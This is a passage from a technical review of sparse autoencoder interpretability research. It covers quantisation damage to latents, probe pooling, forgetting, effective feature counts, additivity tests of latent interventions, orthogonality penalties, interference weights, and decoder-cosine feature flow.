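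The evidence against absorption is also indirect. It comes from comparing Matryoshka autoencoders with other types, but all the Matryoshka autoencoders were for Gemma 3 models and the other types were for other models, so both the autoencoder type and the model differ in the comparison.

Some of the losses may even be correct. For example, if a latent represents a noun that directly follows "a", it should switch off when an adjective comes between them. This would fit the large effect of the first adjective.

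The study didn't probe for the noun's meaning, so it doesn't establish whether the activation still contains it. One could train a probe to separate shovels from other tools on bare nouns, then test it on the same nouns with adjectives. The word itself would probably still be easy to decode, since the residual stream starts with the token's embedding, so a harder test would train the probe on "shovel" and test it on "yellow spade".

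### Restoring latents in compressed models

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers to fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The original model is still available, so researchers can compare each latent before and after the rounding. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) used the same autoencoder for both versions, so retraining the dictionary can't have caused the differences. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Duan found that quantisation blurred most of the affected latents and destroyed relatively few.

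Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, went further and put the original values back. If S is the set of latents to restore, the corrected activation is

x_quantised + Σ_{i∈S} (z_i,original − z_i,quantised) d_i

This keeps the reconstruction error of the quantised activation, so restoring no latents leaves that activation unchanged. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each value is relative to the quantised model and is the median over four model families.

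| Latents changed | Restore most damaged | Restore random ones | Set most damaged to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| 256 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2.64 |

Restoration shows which latents' directions contain the damage, but not whether the quantised activation still held the information. The correct values come from the original model, so restoring them would work even if quantisation had erased the information. Sathyanarayanan and Xu call restoration an oracle test for this reason. They also note that the most damaged latents are largely the most active ones, which may be why restoring them helps so much.

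Setting the damaged latents to zero made predictions worse, so their blurred values probably still carried useful information. But zeroing strong latents also creates unusual activations, which could themselves make predictions worse.

Rounding to four bits lowered the latents' total value by about 2.3%, while random noise of the same size as the rounding error raised it by 2.2%. Rounding turns small numbers into zeros, which deletes part of the signal. Noise can turn on inactive latents but can't push them below zero. The size of an error alone therefore doesn't show whether it will turn latents off or falsely turn them on.

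### Information that disappears when vectors are averaged

Many probes are applied to the average of all tokens' activations, so they can miss a concept that is present on only a few tokens.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) measured this effect in SigLIP, a vision model that divides an image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a vector. In one task, the probe had to identify the colour and shape of a small target among 10 to 50 distracting objects. The researchers kept the vision model fixed and changed only how they combined the patch vectors. A probe got credit for a pair of images only if it was right both before and after the target changed.

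| How the probe reads the patches | Synthetic images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for the whole image | At most 3.5% | About 4% |
| Learned weights that favour relevant patches | 93.5% | 17% |
| Only the patches that contain the target | 99.3% | 33% |

Chance was 2.8% on the synthetic images. On natural images, where the task was to name the colours of two objects of the same kind, a probe given only the question scored 2.3%.

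Dilution explains the first row. If a change to the target affects M of the N patches, it moves the average by only M/N times the average change in those patches, or 0.8% of that change for 4 patches out of 500. Changes to other objects also move the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that these irrelevant changes moved the whole-image vectors 7 to 15 times as much as changes to the target did. With learned weights, the ratio was about 0.3.

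The synthetic result rules out loss in the model, because the patch vectors contained almost everything the task needed. The result on natural images is less clear. Even with the correct patches, the probe failed on two thirds of the pairs, possibly because of missing information, a weak probe or imprecise labels.

One reason to test for a silent latent's concept at the exact token where the latent should fire is that averaging over tokens first may make it look as if the language model has lost the concept. If the concept is missing at that token, a probe with learned weights over all tokens can show whether it is somewhere else in the text.

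### Lost capacity or a broken readout

When a network learns a new task, it often gets worse at an old one. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes. The old task's features may have become harder to read, or they may be intact while the later layers read them along outdated directions. Retraining the readout fixes the second problem but not necessarily the first.

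They measure how exclusively a network represents feature i with its allocated capacity:

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

Here w_i is the feature's direction scaled by how strongly the network represents it, and the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all others. Capacity falls when the feature turns towards another, or when a feature that overlaps with others becomes weaker, which the paper calls fading.

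Low capacity doesn't always mean information is gone. Each of the two directions with an overlap of 0.6 has a capacity of 0.74. The paper states that a perfect linear readout requires a capacity of 1, but the vector (1, −0.75) reads the first of these features exactly. If that feature fades to half its strength, its capacity drops to 0.41, but doubling the readout vector still recovers it, with twice as much noise. Each of the three directions 120 degrees apart has a capacity of 0.67, close to the 0.74 of the recoverable pair, but their strengths can cancel completely.

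Masip and colleagues applied the idea to a vision transformer that learned five image-classification tasks in sequence. They tracked features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that shares one code across several versions of a model but has a separate decoder for each. The directions for important features overlapped about as much as before, but many faded, meaning they became shorter. They then built a new readout from the current decoder directions, weighted by how important each originally was. This readout restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

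This conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Projecting onto decoder directions that overlap also picks up interference, so they are not ideal for readout. A feature that has only faded can also still be recovered until noise hides it. Training a fresh classifier on the final model's activations would test more directly whether the information was still there. Masip and colleagues describe the case study as preliminary and note that a different crosscoder might give different results.

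### Counting effective features

A network that represents more features than it has neurons might seem certain to lose information. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure this from an autoencoder's codes. They compute each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs and then calculate

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

ψ = F / N

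where N is the number of neurons in the layer. F is the number of effective features. Ten equally active latents give an F of 10, and rare or weak latents count for less. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at least some of the time, but F was only 5,600. The paper interprets a ψ above 1 as lossy compression.

Across 100 toy networks that stored 20 features in five neurons, values of the measure computed from autoencoder codes had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed from the networks' own weights. In a separate test, F stopped growing with dictionary size if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Under a weak penalty, it kept growing as latents split into finer ones.

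However, the formula ignores the directions of the latents and which ones fire together, so it can't be used to tell whether information is lost. Suppose 1,000 different directions lie in a plane and exactly one feature is active at a time. With no noise, each activation identifies its feature exactly, yet ψ is 500 if all the features are equally common. With three directions 120 degrees apart, ψ can be 1.5 whether or not information is lost. Nothing is lost when at most two features are active at a time and strengths can't be negative, but information is lost when all three are active and cancel.

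Basis failure also changes the result, since replacing two equally active latents with one merged latent halves F without changing the model. The value for a single network is therefore weak evidence of what its activations have lost. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the autoencoder and recommend using it to compare networks under identical settings. In one such comparison, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%.

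### Diagnosing a silent latent

Combining several of these tests can show where a concept went missing. The procedure starts with a latent that normally activates on a concept, such as shovels, and a set of texts that contain the concept but do not activate the latent.

1. **Build matched texts.** Pair each text with one that differs only in the concept, for example by replacing "shovel" with "rake". Keep some words and sentences for testing only, including synonyms such as "spade". Take every activation from the same layer and position, without averaging over tokens.
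2. **Probe the activation.** Try a linear probe first and then a small nonlinear one, both with the arbitrary-label control. If they fail, check other tokens and layers.
3. **Search for a better code.** If a probe succeeded, keep the dictionary fixed and search for the best code with the same number of active latents, as in the encoder swaps on synthetic data. See whether the shovel latent switches on for shovels and stays off for rakes.
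4. **Probe the reconstruction.** If the latent stays off, train a new probe on the autoencoder's original output x̂. If it succeeds, use the identity for w · x̂ to find which latents supply the signal.
5. **Look for what was left out.** If the probe on x̂ fails, train one on the error and repeat the search with more active latents. If the shovel latent now switches on, the original limit was too tight. If it stays off, the dictionary may lack a suitable direction.

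| Result | Diagnosis | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Every probe fails on x | Loss in the model | Only that these probes couldn't find the concept with the available data. Identical activations for two matched texts would prove that the difference is lost at that layer and position. |
| A probe works on x, and the search switches the latent on | Encoder error | The dictionary can represent the concept with this many latents, and the encoder missed it. |
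| Probes work on x and x̂, but the search leaves the latent off | Basis failure | The autoencoder kept the information in other latents. This doesn't show which latents match the model's own features. |
| A probe works on x but not on x̂, and the search leaves the latent off | Loss in the autoencoder | The activation contains information that the same kind of probe can't read from the reconstruction. |

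A diagnosis of encoder error is most reliable when the search also lowers reconstruction error. The opposite result is weaker evidence, because a badly wrong dictionary can hide encoder errors. Absorption should appear as basis failure, since the search will select one latent for "yellow shovel" over separate latents for its parts.

The causes may also differ between texts. "Yellow shovel" might have its own latent while "broken shovel" falls just below the encoder's threshold. A probe score averaged over both would hide the difference, so it is better to run the procedure separately for each group of similar texts.

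## What happens in the model when overlapping latents are changed

Two latents can overlap and often fire together without affecting the network's output, for example if later layers don't use the direction the latents share. Effective interference depends only on the code and the decoder, so it doesn't measure whether the overlap affects the output. To test that, researchers change the latents inside the model and run the remaining layers.

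Statistics can be misleading about the effect of changing even one latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect that a probe's weights implied for each latent with the effect of actually removing it. The two effects had opposite signs in 11 to 24% of cases. Where the signs agreed, the implied effect was typically 7.5 to 11 times the actual one. In 548 cases, setting a latent to zero had a measurable effect, but in 213 of these the latent never fired at the final token, the only position the probe read.

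### Changing two latents together

A test for a pair of latents needs four runs of the model: one with both latents, one with each latent alone, and one with neither. Let g be a number that describes the output, such as the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong next words. Then

interaction = g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

The interaction is zero if removing both latents has the same effect as the two separate removals added together.

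The table compares two small examples. The first uses the earlier directions d₁ and d₂, with an overlap of 0.6, and a later layer that projects the activation onto d₁. The second has two perpendicular latents and a neuron that adds their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. In both examples, every latent has a value of 1.

| Example | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
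| Overlapping latents, linear reading | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular latents, ReLU neuron | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the second overlapping latent lowers the reading for the first by 0.6. This is interference, but the effects of the two latents still add exactly. The perpendicular latents don't interfere, yet their effects don't add, because the neuron fires only when both are present. A joint test therefore detects nonlinear computation. To detect interference, researchers have to change one latent and check whether the readings for others change.

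A measured effect of zero can also be an artefact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a latent that matched a true feature but pointed in the opposite direction. Pushing the latent in the wrong direction had exactly zero effect because the model's final ReLU clipped the change.

### The SAR score

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, extended the joint test to 16 latents at a time. Their score, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), measures how much of the model's response the separate effects fail to predict:

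1. For each prompt, choose the 16 latents with the highest values at one layer and token.
2. Draw 384 random combinations, keeping each latent with a probability of one half.
3. For each combination, subtract the contributions z_i d_i of the other latents from the activation. Leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the output g.
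5. Use 256 combinations to fit a constant and one effect per latent, and predict g for the other 128.
6. Divide the mean squared prediction error by the variance of g.

The result is SAR₁. SAR₂ comes from the same procedure with an extra term for each of the 120 pairs. For the ReLU neuron in the table, the ideal values are 1/3 for SAR₁ and 0 for SAR₂.

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and comparing two numbers. At the main layers tested, the median SAR₁ was between 0.015 and 0.082, so separate effects predicted about 92% or more of the variation in the typical prompt. Adding the effects of pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

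Separate effects predicted much less when the researchers combined steering directions, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 published directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each the decoder direction of a latent at a different layer. They measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark for 1,024 combinations, using half for fitting and half for testing. SAR fell from 0.64 with separate effects to 0.39 with pairs, and the rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78.

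The improvement was uneven, and the pairwise model had a higher error in five of the 14 subjects. It probably fitted some noise, because it has 137 coefficients and each subject had only 100 questions. The scores are also approximate. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, SAR₁ for 16 directions was 0.78.

These results are weak evidence about overlap within one dictionary, because every direction came from a different layer. Accuracy is also a highly nonlinear measure, because each answer is either right or wrong. Two directions might each push an answer halfway towards changing, so that the answer changes only when the two are combined.

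### Reconstruction error and joint effects

Even when a dictionary reconstructs activations well, the joint effects of its latents may not be predictable. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B on three of the tasks. They measured how often predictions based on the latents' separate effects got the direction of a change wrong, and how much worse the predicted best combination was than the actual best.

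FVU had correlations of −0.11 to 0.03 with these two errors, while SAR₁ had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43. This comparison is biased towards SAR because SAR measures errors in the same kind of prediction. The test also left the reconstruction error in place for every combination, so a large reconstruction error could have little effect on the predictions. Still, the result shows that a low FVU is not a substitute for testing joint effects.

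### Overlap or later layers

Overlap alone can't make SAR positive; a nonlinear step must follow the activation. Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, regardless of the angles between the latents, and in their checks with linear outputs it was zero up to rounding error. Overlap may still affect how strongly a nonlinear step responds.

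Two other results fit this explanation. SAR₁ fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, as expected when fewer nonlinear layers follow. For name copying in Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Removing only half of each contribution also lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings, because a nonlinear function is closer to linear over a smaller range.

To test whether the choice of latents also matters, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same sum and subspace. The original latents had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B (0.022 against 0.120) but tiny for number comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

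This control keeps the later layers fixed, but it doesn't isolate overlap. Mixing changes the overlap of individual pairs while preserving the sum of all the cross terms, but it also spreads large contributions over many components. If one latent caused almost the whole response, its effect would be nearly additive because the other latents would contribute little for it to interact with. Mixing would split that latent into 16 parts that could interact. Some of the original latents' advantage may therefore come from their unequal sizes.

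A more direct control would change only the overlap. The direction d₂ is 0.6d₁ plus a perpendicular part of length 0.8. Researchers could repeat the joint test twice, once removing only the perpendicular part of the second latent and once removing 80% of the whole latent, and compare the interactions. Both changes have the same length, but only the second overlaps with d₁. If the interactions were about equal across many pairs, overlap would not be their main cause.

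In a related analysis from their study of massive activations, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal harmed each model most and split each latent's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a perpendicular part. Removing only the perpendicular parts, one latent at a time, produced 71 to 107% of the total harm from removing the whole latents in nine models. The dominant direction therefore accounted for little of the harm in most of these models. The effects of the two parts don't have to add up to the effect of the whole latent, because the loss is nonlinear.

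### Predicting side effects from overlap

If overlap causes side effects, changing a latent with many close neighbours should disturb more other latents. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's decoder direction to the activation and counted how many latents changed at a later layer.

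In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of this count was crowding, the average absolute cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was the size of the latent's direct effect on the next-token scores. Geometry alone barely predicted the count in Pythia.

Duan also used these statistics to choose new latents that should have few side effects. In GPT-2, latents predicted to be clean disturbed 3.5 others per unit of effect, compared with 4.0 for those predicted to be messy. The relative difference was larger in Llama, at 0.21 against 0.28, with a wider set of predictors. Overlap is therefore a useful warning in some dictionaries. But these results are correlations across existing latents, so they don't show that separating the directions would reduce side effects.

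### Training nearly orthogonal dictionaries

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce side effects by pushing the decoder directions apart. They fine-tuned a TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B to minimise

‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²

The second term penalises every overlap between latents, whether or not they fire together. The researchers applied it to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each training step to save computation. They then froze the decoder, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

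With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, even the best possible spacing leaves a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.02. The penalty can therefore remove large overlaps but not the many small ones.

Miller and colleagues justify the penalty by proving an upper bound on the difference between an intervention's actual and intended effects. Their proof assumes that the model reads features by projecting onto the decoder directions. Under that assumption, raising d₁ by 1 also raises the reading for d₂ by 0.6. A model that reads the second feature with the vector (0, 1.25) would not have this side effect, so the bound does not show that overlap is always harmful.

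Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not fall as the penalty increased. Reconstruction may still have worsened, because fine-tuning could adapt the model to a less accurate autoencoder. With the strongest penalty, about a third fewer latents remained in use than with no penalty. Levinson's similar penalty harmed reconstruction at its strongest setting.

In 30 problems containing male first names, Miller and colleagues turned off the latent for the name in the problem and turned on the latent for another name. With 12 names, this gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

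This measures whether the intended change worked. The evidence that the changes were better isolated is weaker:

| Penalty λ | New name appears | Original text preserved | Change in latent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | – | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | – | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 74.9% | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The third column is the share of the original answer that reappeared in the same order after the swap. The last column compares which latents the model used before and after, with lower values meaning a smaller change. The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, but the two weaker penalties did worse. Each version had its own fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. It shows that a model can adapt to a less overlapping dictionary, but not that the original model's features were nearly orthogonal.

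### Interference weights

Even with a perfect dictionary, some apparent connections between features may be by-products of superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate this with a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector x contains the feature strengths, and column i of W is the direction of feature i. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the virtual weight from feature j to feature i, the strength of their connection through the compressed space. The task only requires each feature to connect to itself. But the virtual weight between two different features is the inner product of their directions, which can't be zero for every pair here. For d₁ and d₂, the weight would be 0.6 even though neither feature helps to compute the other.

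Olah and colleagues call these by-products interference weights. They consider two ways to identify such weights. One compares the virtual weights with those the network would have if every feature had its own dimension. The other removes each weight separately and measures the change in loss, since removing an interference weight should not increase the loss. Both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

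Discarding small weights can't reliably remove interference, because useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size. They did in a second toy network, which computed connections between 128 features in 16 dimensions. Retraining the first network from another random seed was more informative, because the useful weights were large in both runs while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say they have low confidence in its claims.

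*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduced the second network, except that it kept the compression weights fixed during training. It also tested weights jointly, keeping the highest-ranked ones and setting all the others to zero, rather than removing them one at a time, because two weights that do the same job can each look useless when removed alone. A method that learned the ranking from such joint removals identified useful weights far better than simple measures, including weight size and how often two features were active together. The network had a lower loss with some interference weights removed than with all its weights.

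Interference weights also make interventions harder to interpret. If changing one latent changes another, the connection is real, but it may not help the model with any task. A later summary by Anthropic's interpretability team on its Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes a weight's "effectiveness", an estimate of how much it affects the function the model computes, from its "helpfulness", which is how removing it alone affects the loss. An effective weight can therefore be harmful, meaning that removing it lowers the loss.

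### Cosine similarity across layers

Researchers often compare decoder directions to trace how latents at one layer influence those at the next. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, checked this method against interventions in Pythia-160M. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP (its block of neurons), and the residual stream after layer 8.

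They then looked for groups of three latents: one already active after layer 7, one in the MLP's output, and a target after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate groups, 38,125 showed a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither of the other two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. With a threshold of 0.4, this was still true of 62.1%.

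The effect was strong in 70.2% of groups where the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of groups overall. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a direct influence, though a low one does little to rule it out.

The 88% figure counts groups, so the same MLP latent and target may appear many times with different partners. The result was also weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked groups. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 missed 53.6% of the strong effects there, and a threshold of 0.4 missed 18.9%.

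Part of the problem is that decoder cosine compares two directions that write, while the target latent reads with its encoder. Removing an MLP latent with value z_u and decoder direction d_u changes the target's encoder score by

−z_u (w_t · d_u)

where w_t is the target's encoder direction. In an untied autoencoder, this change can be large even when the decoder cosine is low. The product w_t · d_u is just as cheap to compute from the weights and would be a better first check, although it also ignores co-activation and whether the change is large enough to switch the target on or off.
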